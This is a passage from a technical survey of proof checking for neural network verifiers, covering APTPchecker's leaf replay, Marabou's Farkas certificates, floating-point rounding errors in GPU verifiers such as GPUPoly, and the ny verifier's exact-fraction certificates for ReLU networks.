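Bound propagation needed a multiplier β in leaf C of the network certified by hand, but the solver does not, because 0.25 + x ≤ 0 contradicts the split condition x ≥ 0. The checker uses none of the GPU's values for α, β, l or u, so a negative β or a wrong interval in the verifier cannot make its answer wrong. For the altered margin m*(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − 0.75·ReLU(2x), Gurobi would find a counterexample such as x = 1 in leaf A, and the checker would return "uncertified".

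If the checker accepts a file, the property holds, but the verifier may still have reached its answer through an invalid step. For example, if a bug produces a false bound on a leaf that contains no counterexample, the checker still accepts the leaf. This is enough for a user who only wants to know whether the property holds, but a developer looking for bugs in the verifier would learn more from a replay.

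The file is therefore a plan for dividing up a search. A file with one empty pattern is a valid tree whose only leaf is the root box, and the checker would accept it if Gurobi could solve the entire problem in one piece. The splits make the pieces small enough for the solver. A leaf reduces to a linear program without whole-number variables only if the recorded phases fix every unstable neuron. Duong and colleagues argue that every leaf reduces to such a "simple LP", but leaf 3 fixes only one of four neurons. In the experiments below, hundreds of neurons were typically still undecided, and Gurobi may have to try both phases of each in its own search.

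The published pseudocode is also wrong if implemented literally, because it adds each leaf's constraints to a single model and never removes them. When the checker reaches leaf 5, which requires v₄ to be active, the model would still require v₄ to be inactive. This contradiction would make leaf 5 infeasible even if it contained a counterexample. The accompanying text correctly describes a separate problem for each leaf.

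### Neuron stabilization and leaf pruning

Gurobi takes longer when more neurons are undecided. Before checking any leaf, APTPchecker therefore performs neuron stabilization, which looks for neurons that have the same phase on the whole root box. It goes through the layers in order, estimates the bounds on each neuron's input, and then tries to tighten the bounds of neurons that still seem unstable through optimization. If a neuron is shown to be always active, the single equation y = z replaces its four inequalities and its phase variable. If it is always inactive, y = 0 replaces them.

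The second optimization prunes leaves. Once the checker has proved a leaf infeasible, it tries the leaf's parent, which has one fewer split. If the parent is infeasible too, the checker can skip the other leaves below it, since their regions lie inside the parent's. It then moves up another level. In the hand-certified network, the checker could prove leaf A infeasible, then the region x ≥ 0 above it, then the root, without checking the other three leaves.

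A parent can be infeasible even though the verifier had to split it, because the verifier's linear bounds were too loose, while the checker's encoding is exact. If the property is true, no subproblem contains a counterexample, so every parent up to the root is infeasible. However, each step up the tree leaves one more neuron undecided, so Gurobi may not be able to prove infeasibility in reasonable time. The checker therefore needs a rule for when to stop moving up the tree, which Duong and colleagues mention but do not specify.

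In tests of APTPchecker, pruning alone increased the number of solved problems by 5%, stabilization alone by 36%, and the two together by 46%. Without either, 17 problems had trees with more than 2,000 leaves, and the largest had over 10,000. With both, the checker never had to solve more than 1,000 subproblems for one property. It can also check many leaves in parallel because the leaves don't depend on one another.

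### Tests on 400 problems

Duong and colleagues tested the checker on 16 image classifiers. Eight were fully connected networks with 64 to 3,072 neurons and up to 1.7 million weights, and eight were convolutional networks with 320 to 3,920 neurons. For each network they sampled robustness properties at random until they had 25 that held, which gave 400 problems. A property can enter such a set only after someone has verified it, so the set leaves out properties that no available tool could settle.

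Duong and colleagues excluded the ACAS Xu networks from their initial benchmarks because these networks have so few inputs that verifiers solved them without splitting neurons, which would leave nothing to record in an activation pattern tree. TorchLean's leaf file can describe such runs, but not the runs that the tree format suits. They also excluded residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, because APTPchecker does not support them yet. They call this an engineering limitation, which seems right, since a skip connection only adds two layers' outputs, and addition is linear.

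The main comparison was with Marabou, a verifier that had its own proof format and checker. A problem counted as solved if verification, proof generation and checking together took at most 1,000 seconds.

| Networks | Problems | NeuralSAT with APTPchecker | Marabou with its checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 200 | 186 | 69 |
| Convolutional | 200 | 177 | 1 |
| Total | 400 | 363 | 70 |

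These figures compare two complete pipelines, not two checkers. If Marabou fails to prove a property in time, its checker never gets a proof to check, and the totals do not show how often this happened. The figures come from the version submitted to the conference. The slides for the published paper omit this comparison and report one that isolates the checkers. For 54 problems that Marabou verified, Duong and colleagues extracted an APTP proof and timed both checkers:

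| Checker | Median time | Mean time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou's checker | 4 s | 204 s | 785 s |
| APTPchecker | 3 s | 9 s | 38 s |

(The slides have the mean and median headings swapped, but a mean of 4 seconds is impossible with a median of 204, because half of the times would be at least 204 seconds.) The two were about equally fast on a typical problem, but APTPchecker was more than 20 times faster on the hard ones. The slides do not explain why the set has 54 problems when the earlier version counted 70 that Marabou had both verified and checked.

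Another test used proofs from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each in two configurations. The verifiers proved between 337 and 400 of the properties, depending on the configuration. APTPchecker confirmed 93.7 to 99.4% of these proofs, leaving at most about 25 unconfirmed in any configuration. Duong and colleagues attribute unsolved cases mainly to leaves too hard for the solver, and they do not report finding a false "verified" answer.

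The two verifiers produced quite different trees. The next table gives the number of leaf problems per proof and the number of undecided neurons per leaf problem for each verifier's best configuration.

| Verifier | Leaf problems, mean | Leaf problems, median | Undecided neurons, mean | Undecided neurons, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralSAT | 95 | 36 | 601 | 545 |
| α,β-CROWN | 230 | 180 | 414 | 179 |

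α,β-CROWN's trees are larger, but their leaves are easier to solve. Since the checker can spread leaves over many processor cores, a large tree of easy leaves may be preferable to a small tree of hard ones. Duong and colleagues suggest that developers could use the fastest search while they work on a network, and switch to one that produces convenient proofs once all the properties hold.

Even α,β-CROWN's trees were small compared with the runs of about 200,000 branches that Wang and colleagues report. If Gurobi needed one second per leaf, the 64-core machine used in these tests would take about 52 minutes to check 200,000 leaves with perfect parallelization, three times the time limit. Pruning might remove many of the leaves, but the published results do not show how well it works on trees that large.

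### Assumptions behind "certified"

Duong and colleagues argue that APTPchecker is sound and complete because it introduces no approximation. They acknowledge that this argument assumes the solver is correct, note that proof checkers commonly rely on a few external tools, and suggest running several solvers to guard against errors in any one of them.

Gurobi works in floating point. By default, it accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 10⁻⁶, and treats a phase variable as an integer if it lies within 10⁻⁵ of 0 or 1. These tolerances are mostly safe because they enlarge the set of acceptable solutions. The solver may then report a spurious counterexample, which makes the checker refuse to certify a true property. The dangerous error is a false "infeasible", which can occur if rounding inside the solver excludes a real solution. APTPchecker would accept this answer. Marabou's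 unsound answers in the 2024 competition had a similar cause. Rerunning the leaf with another solver would make the error less likely to pass, but two floating-point solvers may have trouble with the same constraints.

APTPchecker could also certify a false property if its intermediate bounds are wrong. It ignores the verifier's l and u and computes its own bounds for the encoding, and an interval that is too narrow can exclude a counterexample. Suppose the checker computed −2 ≤ z₂ ≤ 0.2, the same wrong interval as in the corrupted certificate for m*. The constraint y ≤ 0.2p would then exclude every input above x = 0.1. The margin is at least 0.2 on the remaining inputs, so Gurobi would correctly report that the constraints are infeasible, and the checker would certify a false property. A wrong bound in the stabilization step could have the same effect by fixing an unstable neuron as always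 inactive.

The algorithm does not check these bounds later, and Duong and colleagues do not explain how the program rounds them. A cautious implementation could compute them using interval arithmetic with directed rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The encoding would remain exact, and the only drawback of the wider intervals would be more work for the solver.

APTPchecker has about 800 lines of Python, 200 of them for the optimizations, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have about 20,000 lines. Duong and colleagues examined it with CrossHair, a tool that runs a program on symbolic inputs to look for cases that violate a stated condition. They first reduced the code to about 100 lines, removed the optimizations and replaced Gurobi's answer with a simple made-up test. CrossHair confirmed 58 execution paths before it reached its time limit, and its overall result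 was "unknown".

The conditions printed in the paper require the program to return "certified" exactly when every leaf passes. They cover only the loop over the leaves, so a program could meet them and still have a mistake in the ReLU encoding, the bounds or the pruning. An empty list of leaves would also satisfy them, so the tree test must come first.

### Marabou's certificates and exact arithmetic

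A checker can verify each "infeasible" result without relying on the solver if the solver also exports a Farkas certificate for it. In leaf C, weights of 1 on the constraints −x ≤ 0 and x ≤ −0.25 give the contradiction 0 ≤ −0.25. For constraints Ax ≤ b, Gokavarapu's checker accepts a vector of weights λ only if λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0 hold exactly in rational numbers. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that d + 1 nonzero weights always suffice, where d is the number of variables. Leaf C has one variable and needs two nonzero weights. A Farkas certificate covers only a linear program, so a leaf with undecided neurons would need either further splits until only linear programs remain or a certificate for the integer program.

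Marabou takes this approach. It stores a vector of weights for every leaf, and its checker computes the weighted sum of the network's equations and confirms that it contradicts the variables' bounds. In an example from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, the sum is −f₁ + b₃ − 2f₂ − 4f₃ + 2y = 0. Since f₁, f₂ and f₃ are at least 0, b₃ is at most 0 and y is at most −1, the left side cannot exceed −2, so the equation has no solution. The checker calls no solver. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that if rounding in the verifier has made a vector invalid, the leaf fails the check and the user gets a warning. The original checker was written in C++, but *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) reimplements it in the proof assistant Imandra with arbitrary-precision arithmetic. The disadvantage of this approach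 is that the proofs, which include lemmas for tightened bounds, are large. Removing unused lemmas made them 37 to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88%, while verification took 7 to 20% longer.

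## GPUPoly and the control of rounding errors on a GPU

Arbitrary-precision arithmetic, which Marabou's reimplemented checker uses, removes rounding errors, but it is far too slow for a search that bounds hundreds of thousands of subproblems. GPU verifiers use floating-point numbers instead and round after almost every operation. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits (about seven decimal digits), and a 64-bit one keeps 53 (about sixteen).

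### A negative bound that comes out positive

Suppose the backward pass on a leaf ends with the sum

16,777,216 − 0.25 − 16,777,216 + 0.125.

The exact result is −0.125, so the leaf is unproved. Just below 16,777,216 (2²⁴), neighboring 32-bit numbers are 1 apart, so the first subtraction rounds 16,777,215.75 to 16,777,216. The next step gives 0 and the final result is 0.125, so the verifier closes an unproved leaf that may contain a counterexample.

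Trained networks rarely produce such large numbers, but a much smaller error is enough to make the computed bound positive if the true bound is just below zero. A verifier stops working on a leaf as soon as the computed bound is positive, so many leaves may close with bounds only slightly above zero.

### The worst case for a sum of products

Bound propagation consists almost entirely of sums of products. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) sets out the standard error model for them, in which each operation returns the exact result multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in absolute value. This u, called the unit roundoff, is unrelated to a neuron's upper bound u. It is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁻⁵³ in 64-bit arithmetic.

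In a sum of n products, each product goes through at most n roundings: one for the multiplication and up to n − 1 for the additions. The error of the whole sum is therefore at most

nu/(1 − nu) · (|a₁x₁| + |a₂x₂| + … + |aₙxₙ|),

as long as nu is less than 1 and no result is too large or too small for the number format. The bound depends on the absolute products, so terms that cancel can leave a small sum with a large error, as in the example above.

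A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so the last step of the backward pass, which minimizes a·x + c over the box, adds 3,072 products. In 32-bit arithmetic, nu is 3,072/16,777,216, or about 0.00018. If the absolute values of the products add up to 100, the error can be as large as 0.018, and a computed bound of 0.01 would be too small to prove the leaf. A bound of 0.02 would be enough only if the coefficients in a were exact, but they also contain rounding errors from the earlier layers.

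In 64-bit arithmetic, the same sum has an error of at most 3.4 × 10⁻¹¹. In 16-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻¹¹ and nu is 1.5, so the formula no longer applies.

### Why typical errors are smaller

The worst case occurs only if every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. Usually some results round up and others down, so most of the error cancels. If the errors were independent and averaged zero, their sum would grow roughly with the square root of n, which is about 55 here. The error in the example would then be about 0.0003.

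Measurements in *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) support this. The paper describes a system that lets users check whether a cloud provider ran the neural network they asked for. It compares the results of the same operations on four types of GPU. For transformer networks, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds.

TAO can use measured errors as thresholds because it checks one output at a time, but a proof about all inputs cannot use them this way. Rounding errors depend systematically on the weights and the data, and a particular network's weights may make them add up. The search also makes errors in the wrong direction more likely, because gradient ascent raises the computed bound, including any rounding error in it, and the verifier closes exactly those leaves whose computed bound is positive.

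Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make a verifier's answer wrong in practice. They changed the brightness of an image until MIPVerify, a verifier based on an optimization solver, could only just prove the network robust around it. They then found images within the permitted distance that the network classified differently when it was run.

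### Summation order, fused operations and TF32

The order of additions can change a floating-point result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A GPU divides a long sum among many threads, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the batch size.

The worst-case bound above holds for every order of summation, so a verifier can use it whichever order the GPU uses. But a checker may not reproduce a verifier's bounds exactly. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, modified auto_LiRPA to run on two GPUs. The bounds were identical to the last bit when the GPUs shared only the storage of the weights and still performed the same operations, but changed by 3 to 6 × 10⁻⁸ when the GPUs divided the sums in a pair of layers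 between them. This is another reason for a checker to use the one-sided comparison that the TorchLean paper describes.

GPUs often combine a multiplication and the following addition into one operation that rounds only once. This changes the result, but the worst-case bound still holds because there are fewer roundings. The bound does not automatically cover faster algorithms that compute different sums, such as Winograd convolution, which transforms the data before multiplying. According to Jia and Rinard, Winograd convolution has larger errors than other methods.

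Many NVIDIA GPUs can also compute matrix products in a reduced-precision mode called TF32. It rounds each factor to 11 significant bits before multiplying and adds the products in 32-bit precision. Rounding both factors can change a product by about 0.1%. In the example with 3,072 products, this could add an error of about 0.1, more than five times the worst case for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

A program's data types do not indicate whether it uses TF32, because the numbers are still stored in 32 bits. PyTorch, on which α,β-CROWN runs, has separate TF32 settings for matrix products and convolutions. Since 2022 it has allowed TF32 by default only for convolutions, but any program can change either setting. A "verified" answer from α,β-CROWN does not include these settings, so a user who relies on its 32-bit bounds has to check both in the code of the version that produced the answer.

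### GPUPoly's interval coefficients

GPUPoly, a verifier developed mainly at ETH Zurich, controls rounding errors on the GPU itself, as does the ny verifier described in the next section. Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) describe its method in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*. GPUPoly runs a backward pass with a linear relaxation called DeepPoly, which they consider as precise as CROWN's, the method from which α,β-CROWN developed. GPUPoly doesn't split the problem or optimize α and β, so the root box is its only leaf and coverage is trivial.

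For each coefficient in the backward pass, GPUPoly stores the two ends of an interval that contains the exact value, whereas an ordinary backward pass stores a single number. GPUPoly uses directed rounding whenever it calculates with these intervals.

Suppose a computer keeps only three decimal digits. It would store the coefficient ⅓ as the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. Multiplying by a weight of 0.7 gives 0.2331 and 0.2338, which it rounds outward to 0.233 and 0.234. The exact product, 0.2333…, lies between them. A negative weight would swap the two ends. GPUPoly rounds outward in this way at every multiplication and addition, so the final interval contains the exact bound, and GPUPoly can use its lower end as a proof.

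The standard libraries for matrix products (BLAS libraries) do not support this kind of arithmetic. Müller and colleagues therefore wrote their own multiply-add operation for intervals. They used CUTLASS, an NVIDIA library of code templates, to divide the matrices into tiles that the GPU can process in parallel. They report that sound rounding doubles the memory GPUPoly needs and more than doubles the number of floating-point operations.

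Two other techniques save time and memory. A neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small window of the previous layer, so GPUPoly stores and multiplies only the coefficients in that window. It also skips the backward pass for any neuron that a quick interval calculation shows to be stable. A stable neuron's ReLU relaxation is already exact, so tighter bounds on the neuron's input would not improve it.

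### Measured speed and the choice of precision

Müller and colleagues tested GPUPoly on 16 image classifiers, using a GPU with 16 GB of memory. The table gives the median time per image for six of them. "Robust" training here means DiffAI, a method that trains networks to be easy to verify. PGD training uses adversarial examples but does not aim for provable robustness.

| Network | Neurons | Training | Change allowed per pixel | Images verified | Median time |
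|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×500 (MNIST) | 3,010 | normal | 8/255 | 7,291 of 9,844 | 9.06 ms |
| ConvSuper (MNIST) | 88,000 | normal | 8/255 | 8,885 of 9,901 | 266 ms |
| ConvLarge (CIFAR-10) | 230,000 | robust | 8/255 | 2,838 of 4,615 | 4.54 ms |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 648 of 823 | 397 s |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | 558,000 | robust | 8/255 | 268 of 372 | 16.9 ms |
| ResNet34 (CIFAR-10) | 967,000 | robust | 8/255 | 229 of 356 | 34.5 ms |

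The 34.5 ms highlighted in the paper's abstract, for the network with almost a million neurons, depends heavily on how the network was trained. Robust training leaves few unstable neurons, so GPUPoly can skip most of the work. GPUPoly took more than 20,000 times as long on the PGD-trained ResNet18, which has the same number of neurons as the robust one. Even on robust networks, a small number of images took far longer than the median.

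GPUPoly can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. In Murray's independent tests on five fully connected image classifiers, GPUPoly lost no proofs by accounting for rounding in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it verified at most 0.02% of the test images on four of the five networks, compared with 41 to 74% in 64-bit. (These figures count only images that the network also classified correctly.) The 32-bit results were still sound, but the intervals widened at every operation until they were too wide to verify almost any image.

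A sound GPU verifier may therefore need 64-bit intervals, which take four times as much memory as ordinary 32-bit coefficients. This would be a serious drawback for α,β-CROWN, whose batch size depends on the available memory.

Directed rounding protects only against rounding errors. A wrong index or sign in GPUPoly's code could still produce a false bound, and the paper describes no certificate that would let a separate program detect it.

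### PyRAT and α,β-CROWN

PyRAT, the French verifier that came third in the 2026 competition, also has a sound mode. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, explain that this mode computes two floating-point numbers for each operation, one at or below the exact result and one at or above it. The sound mode runs only on a CPU, and users can switch it off for a faster analysis. A user therefore needs to know which mode produced a "verified" answer to tell whether it accounts for rounding.

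α,β-CROWN uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues ran its predecessor β-CROWN in both 32-bit and 64-bit precision. The sources disagree about whether methods of this type control their rounding errors. Szász and colleagues write that CROWN-type implementations evaluate their final expression with interval arithmetic and correctly bound the real-valued output. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic in their own computation.

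Other evidence supports Murray. Jia and Rinard constructed a network for which rounding errors made CROWN return a wrong result. Müller and colleagues state that CROWN-IBP, a faster related method that also runs on GPUs, is not sound in floating-point arithmetic. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit precision makes each rounding error about 500 million times smaller. This makes a false "verified" much less likely, but it doesn't provide a bound on the total error.

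### Three remedies

A developer can add directed rounding to the whole search, as in GPUPoly. In α,β-CROWN, this would mean replacing PyTorch's matrix routines. The optimization of α and β could stay unchanged, because every permitted value gives a valid bound. Only the pass that closes a leaf and the passes that compute its intermediate bounds need safe rounding.

Alternatively, the verifier can keep its ordinary matrix routines and subtract an error bound afterwards. Let the row vector a contain the stored coefficients of a layer's inputs, let W be the layer's weight matrix, and let y be the outputs of the previous layer. The verifier needs the product aW but computes a slightly different vector a′. With γ = nu/(1 − nu), where n is the length of a, each entry of a′ is wrong by at most the corresponding entry of

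e = γ|a||W|,

where the bars mean that every entry is replaced by its absolute value. The exact expression aWy is then at least

a′y − (e₁Y₁ + e₂Y₂ + …),

where Yⱼ is the largest absolute value that yⱼ can have according to its proven bounds. The verifier can therefore continue with a′ as if it were exact, provided that it subtracts the sum in parentheses from the final bound. It repeats this at every layer, which takes one more matrix product each time. It must also bound the rounding in the slopes and constants and round e itself upward. And the matrix routine has to compute plain sums of products, so the bound fails if the GPU uses TF32 without the verifier accounting for it.

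Murray uses an error bound of this type in a different kind of certifier, which limits how much a network's output can change with its input. It needs to know how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector. An earlier certifier computed this with exact fractions and took tens of hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Murray's version, which uses 64-bit arithmetic and adds the error bound, took 19.5 seconds and gave almost the same values. (Part of the gain came from working with a smaller matrix that gives the same result.)

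The third option is to leave the search unchanged and replay the leaves in a separate checker with exact or outward-rounded arithmetic. Rounding errors in the search can then lead to poor splits or poor values of α and β, but the checker will not accept a false bound. If a leaf closed only because of rounding, the replay gives a zero or negative bound, and the verifier has to split the leaf further.

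| Remedy | Change to the verifier | Extra work | What the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed rounding during the search | new matrix routines for intervals | twice the memory and more than twice the arithmetic | the entire verifier |
| Error bound added afterwards | a correction at each layer | about one more matrix product per layer | the entire verifier, including the way its library adds |
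| Replay of the leaves | export of splits, α, β and evidence for the intermediate bounds | one safe pass per leaf and margin, plus the intermediate bounds | the checker |

Unlike an error bound in the verifier, the replay also catches the verifier's programming errors. A developer could still add such a bound so that fewer leaves fail the replay.

### Growing fractions in an exact replay

A checker can replay a leaf without rounding by using whole numbers of any length, as in the exact volume test for leaf boxes. But at each layer, the backward pass multiplies a coefficient by a 24-bit slope and a 24-bit weight, which adds about 48 bits to its length. After ten layers the coefficients have about 500 bits, and more if the weights differ greatly in size.

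Division makes this worse. The slope of an unstable ReLU's exact upper line has the width of the neuron's interval as its denominator, and this width differs from neuron to neuron. Adding fractions with different denominators tends to multiply the denominators, as in ⅓ + ⅕ + ⅐ = 71/105. A sum over 100 unstable neurons with 24-bit denominators could need a 2,400-bit denominator. If the certificate records a rounded upper line, the checker can avoid these divisions by testing that line at the two ends of the interval, as in the hand-checked example.

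Outward rounding keeps the numbers short. After each step, the checker replaces a long fraction with a shorter one, rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With a fixed denominator of 65,536, for example, 71/105 becomes 44,314/65,536 in a lower bound and 44,315/65,536 in an upper bound. Each replacement changes the value by less than 1/65,536, and keeping 64 or 100 binary digits makes the change far smaller.

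For a lower bound, the checker can round each coefficient of a ReLU output down and carry that one number from layer to layer, instead of both ends of an interval. This works because a ReLU output y is never negative, so if a coefficient a is at least a₀, then ay is at least a₀y. The sign of the rounded coefficient determines whether the proof needs the lower or the upper line, which would be unclear for an interval that contains zero. The inputs in x may be negative, so the checker has to keep both ends of their coefficients in the final step.

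### The cost of replaying a leaf

The amount of computation a replay needs depends mainly on the intermediate bounds. For a network with n layers of N neurons, one backward pass from the output takes roughly nN² multiplications. According to Müller and colleagues, the computation needed to get all the intermediate bounds by backward passes is proportional to n²N³, because every neuron in every layer needs its own passes.

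The estimates below are for two networks, each with six hidden layers. One has 784 inputs and 500 neurons per layer, like the smallest network in the GPUPoly tests. The other has five inputs and 50 neurons per layer, like the ACAS Xu networks. The estimates assume that a CPU core performs a billion multiply-add operations per second and that outward rounding doubles the work.

| | 784 inputs, 500 neurons per layer | 5 inputs, 50 neurons per layer |
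|---|---|---|
| Backward pass for one margin | 1.6 million multiplications, 3 ms | 13,000 multiplications, 0.03 ms |
| All intermediate bounds | 4.5 billion multiplications, 9 s | 2.6 million multiplications, 5 ms |
| 200,000 leaves, bounds shared from the root | 11 minutes | 5 seconds |
| 200,000 leaves, bounds recomputed in each | 3 weeks | 18 minutes |

These times are for one core and one margin. A checker can replay the leaves in parallel, so 64 cores could reduce the three weeks to about eight hours.

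The computationally heavy case may be rare, because α,β-CROWN appears to recompute the intermediate bounds for every leaf mainly after input splits, and the networks in such problems are often small. A checker could also copy GPUPoly's early stop and skip the backward passes for neurons that simple interval arithmetic shows to be stable.

Computing with exact fractions would take much longer. If each multiplication of long fractions took a microsecond, one backward pass through the larger network would take 1.6 seconds, and 200,000 leaves would take almost four days on one core. The intermediate bounds at the root would take another 75 minutes.

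### The real-valued network and the deployed one

Even a replay without rounding error proves the property only for the network in exact arithmetic, so the deployed network may still violate it.

Besides proving this, Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the precision or the order of summation. Every verifier they tested failed to account for some of these differences. Interval arithmetic alone does not solve the problem. If a verifier computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 with 32-bit intervals, every step is exact and the result is [1, 1]. A deployed network that adds the same numbers in a different order can get 0, which lies outside that interval.

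GPUPoly moves each term of a sum outward to the next representable number, and Müller and colleagues claim that its bounds therefore hold for every rounding mode and order of operations. Szász and colleagues say they know of no method that is sound when the order can vary, despite claims to the contrary. They did not list GPUPoly among the verifiers they tested, but the CPU version of DeepPoly, which uses the same relaxation, failed on two of their four types of network. One of those failures involved a change of precision, and GPUPoly's guarantee covers only the precision in which it runs its analysis.

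Murray searched three normally trained image classifiers for inputs where a proof in exact arithmetic failed in 32-bit execution. The search found some, but the permitted changes to the input were only between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual distances, a search among ordinary images found no such failures. Murray then altered the weights to amplify rounding errors, which lowered the networks' accuracy by less than two percentage points. After this change, between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certified test images had a counterexample at the usual distance. A certificate for the real-valued network therefore gives little protection against someone who can choose the weights.

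To fix this, Murray bounds the difference between the two networks layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the difference it receives by roughly as much as its weight matrix can stretch a vector, and it adds its own rounding error. The bound covers every input in the permitted region and every order of summation. With this bound, the share of test inputs that Murray's certifier proved robust in 32-bit execution fell by between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points on five of six networks. On the CIFAR-10 network, it fell from 46% to 19%, or to 33% when the certifier also used measurements from a 64-bit run. In 16-bit execution, the certifier could not certify any input.

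A certificate made of leaves could use the same idea. Suppose the deployed margin differs from m(x) by at most E anywhere in the root box. If every leaf has a lower bound greater than E, the deployed margin is positive too. One value of E is enough for all leaves, but the verifier has to use E instead of zero as the threshold during the search. Otherwise it would close leaves whose bounds lie between zero and E. Computing E also requires a precise description of the arithmetic in the deployed network. Murray assumes standard rounding to the nearest number and leaves fused operators, hardware-specific routines and reduced-precision accelerators to future work.

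## The ny verifier and its exact-rational certificates

The ny verifier accounts for rounding during its search and can also export certificates in exact fractions. Andrew Yates created it and published the source code in 2026 under the account name alabsystems, along with a solver called AY. α,β-CROWN inspired the tool, according to the repository's introductory page, alabsystems' *ny*. ny is written in Rust and runs β-CROWN branch-and-bound with both input and neuron splits.

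### The certificate for |x|

The page demonstrates certificates on a very small network that computes |x|. The property is that the output Y stays below 2 on the root box [−1, 1]. Two hidden neurons are enough, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Both neurons are unstable, with inputs that range from −1 to 1, so the upper line for an input z is ½(z + 1). The first neuron has z = x and the second has z = −x, which gives

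ReLU(x) ≤ ½x + ½ and ReLU(−x) ≤ −½x + ½.

Adding the two lines cancels the terms in x, so Y ≤ 1 on the whole box. This is below the limit of 2, and no tighter bound is possible because |x| reaches 1 at both ends.

With the option `--emit-certificate`, ny writes this argument to a JSON file. The file states the claim, a list of linear inequalities called premises, and a list of multipliers in exact fractions. In the example, the claim is that Y < 2 holds "over the whole input box", which leaves no input in the unsafe region Y ≥ 2. The excerpt on the page shows the first three multipliers (0, 0 and ½) but none of the premises. If y₁ and y₂ are the outputs of the two neurons, the following list would fit:

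| Premise | Reason | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −y₁ ≤ 0 | a ReLU output is never negative | 0 |
| x − y₁ ≤ 0 | a ReLU output is never below its input | 0 |
| 2y₁ − x ≤ 1 | upper line of the first neuron | ½ |
| −y₂ ≤ 0 | a ReLU output is never negative | 0 |
| −x − y₂ ≤ 0 | a ReLU output is never below its input | 0 |
| 2y₂ + x ≤ 1 | upper line of the second neuron | ½ |

Multiplying each premise by its number and adding the results gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, or Y ≤ 1. This is the entailment part of the certificate. The Farkas part adds the unsafe condition, −Y ≤ −2, which gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1.

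The upper lines in the table have whole-number coefficients, which is why their multipliers are ½ and not 1. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes this normal form for certificates in general. An inequality is put in this form by multiplying it by a positive whole number to clear the fractions, then dividing by the greatest common divisor. Two copies of the same inequality then look identical, so a checker can compare them directly. ny may scale its premises differently.

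On screen, ny reports that the output is below 1.9999999, the largest 32-bit floating-point number below 2. Lowering the limit is safe for a proof, since any output below the smaller number is also below 2. The certificate contains no floating-point numbers and states the original limit of 2.

### Connecting the premises to the network

Adding up the premises takes a few lines of code in any language with exact fractions. But the result proves something about the network only if the premises are true of it. Suppose someone triples the output weights, so that the network computes 3|x|. The output at x = 1 is now 3, which violates the property. The old certificate still adds up correctly, because the addition never uses the network file.

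A checker must therefore derive each premise from the original network and root box, or at least test the premise against them. This is easy for |x| because the intervals for both neurons come directly from the root box. For deeper networks, alabsystems writes that ny "re-derives the CROWN bound in exact rational arithmetic" but does not explain how the file justifies the intermediate bounds.

### Eligible networks

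ny can emit certificates for sequential, fully connected ReLU networks with up to 8,192 hidden neurons. "Sequential" means that each layer passes its outputs only to the next one, which rules out the skip connections of residual networks. Transformers and networks with other activation functions are also excluded. A convolution is an affine operation, so ny could in principle convert a convolutional layer to a fully connected one, but the page doesn't mention such a conversion.

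The ACAS Xu networks, with 300 hidden neurons each, are well within the limit. The fully connected networks in the APTPchecker tests and the smallest network in the GPUPoly tests are too. The large convolutional and residual networks in the GPUPoly tests are far outside it.

Even for an eligible network, ny can produce a certificate for a "verified" answer only if the exact bound is strong enough to prove the property. The page mentions an exact CROWN bound but not an exact α-CROWN or β-CROWN bound, so ny may be unable to certify properties that need optimized slopes. The |x| example doesn't test this because its proof uses only upper lines.

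### Proofs that need splits

alabsystems documents the certificate only as a single bound on the undivided root box. The claim in the example covers the whole box, and the page mentions no list of leaves or record of splits. Its overview of methods lists certificates separately from branch-and-bound, and the only evidence it names for branch-and-bound is the answer "verified" or a counterexample. ny may have an undocumented format for proofs that need splits.

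The |x| example cannot settle the question. On any interval that contains zero, the two upper lines add up to the straight line between the endpoints of the graph of |x|. The maximum of that line is also the maximum of |x| on the interval, so proving an upper bound on this network's output never requires a split.

The network certified by hand, with the margin m(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(2x), does need one, because its linear relaxation allows the point x = 0 with neuron outputs 0 and 1, which also satisfies the unsafe condition m ≤ 0. Any non-negative combination of the relaxation's inequalities and the unsafe condition therefore holds at this point, so no multipliers can produce a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1. A branch-and-bound run would correctly answer "verified", but a certificate of the documented kind, built on this relaxation, could not prove it.

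The solver AY has a format that could. alabsystems' *AY* describes certificates for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs) that consist of a tree of splits with an exact Farkas certificate at each leaf. Such a tree can split on a neuron's phase variable p (1 for active, 0 for inactive). For the network above, a single split on the second neuron's phase variable p₂ is enough:

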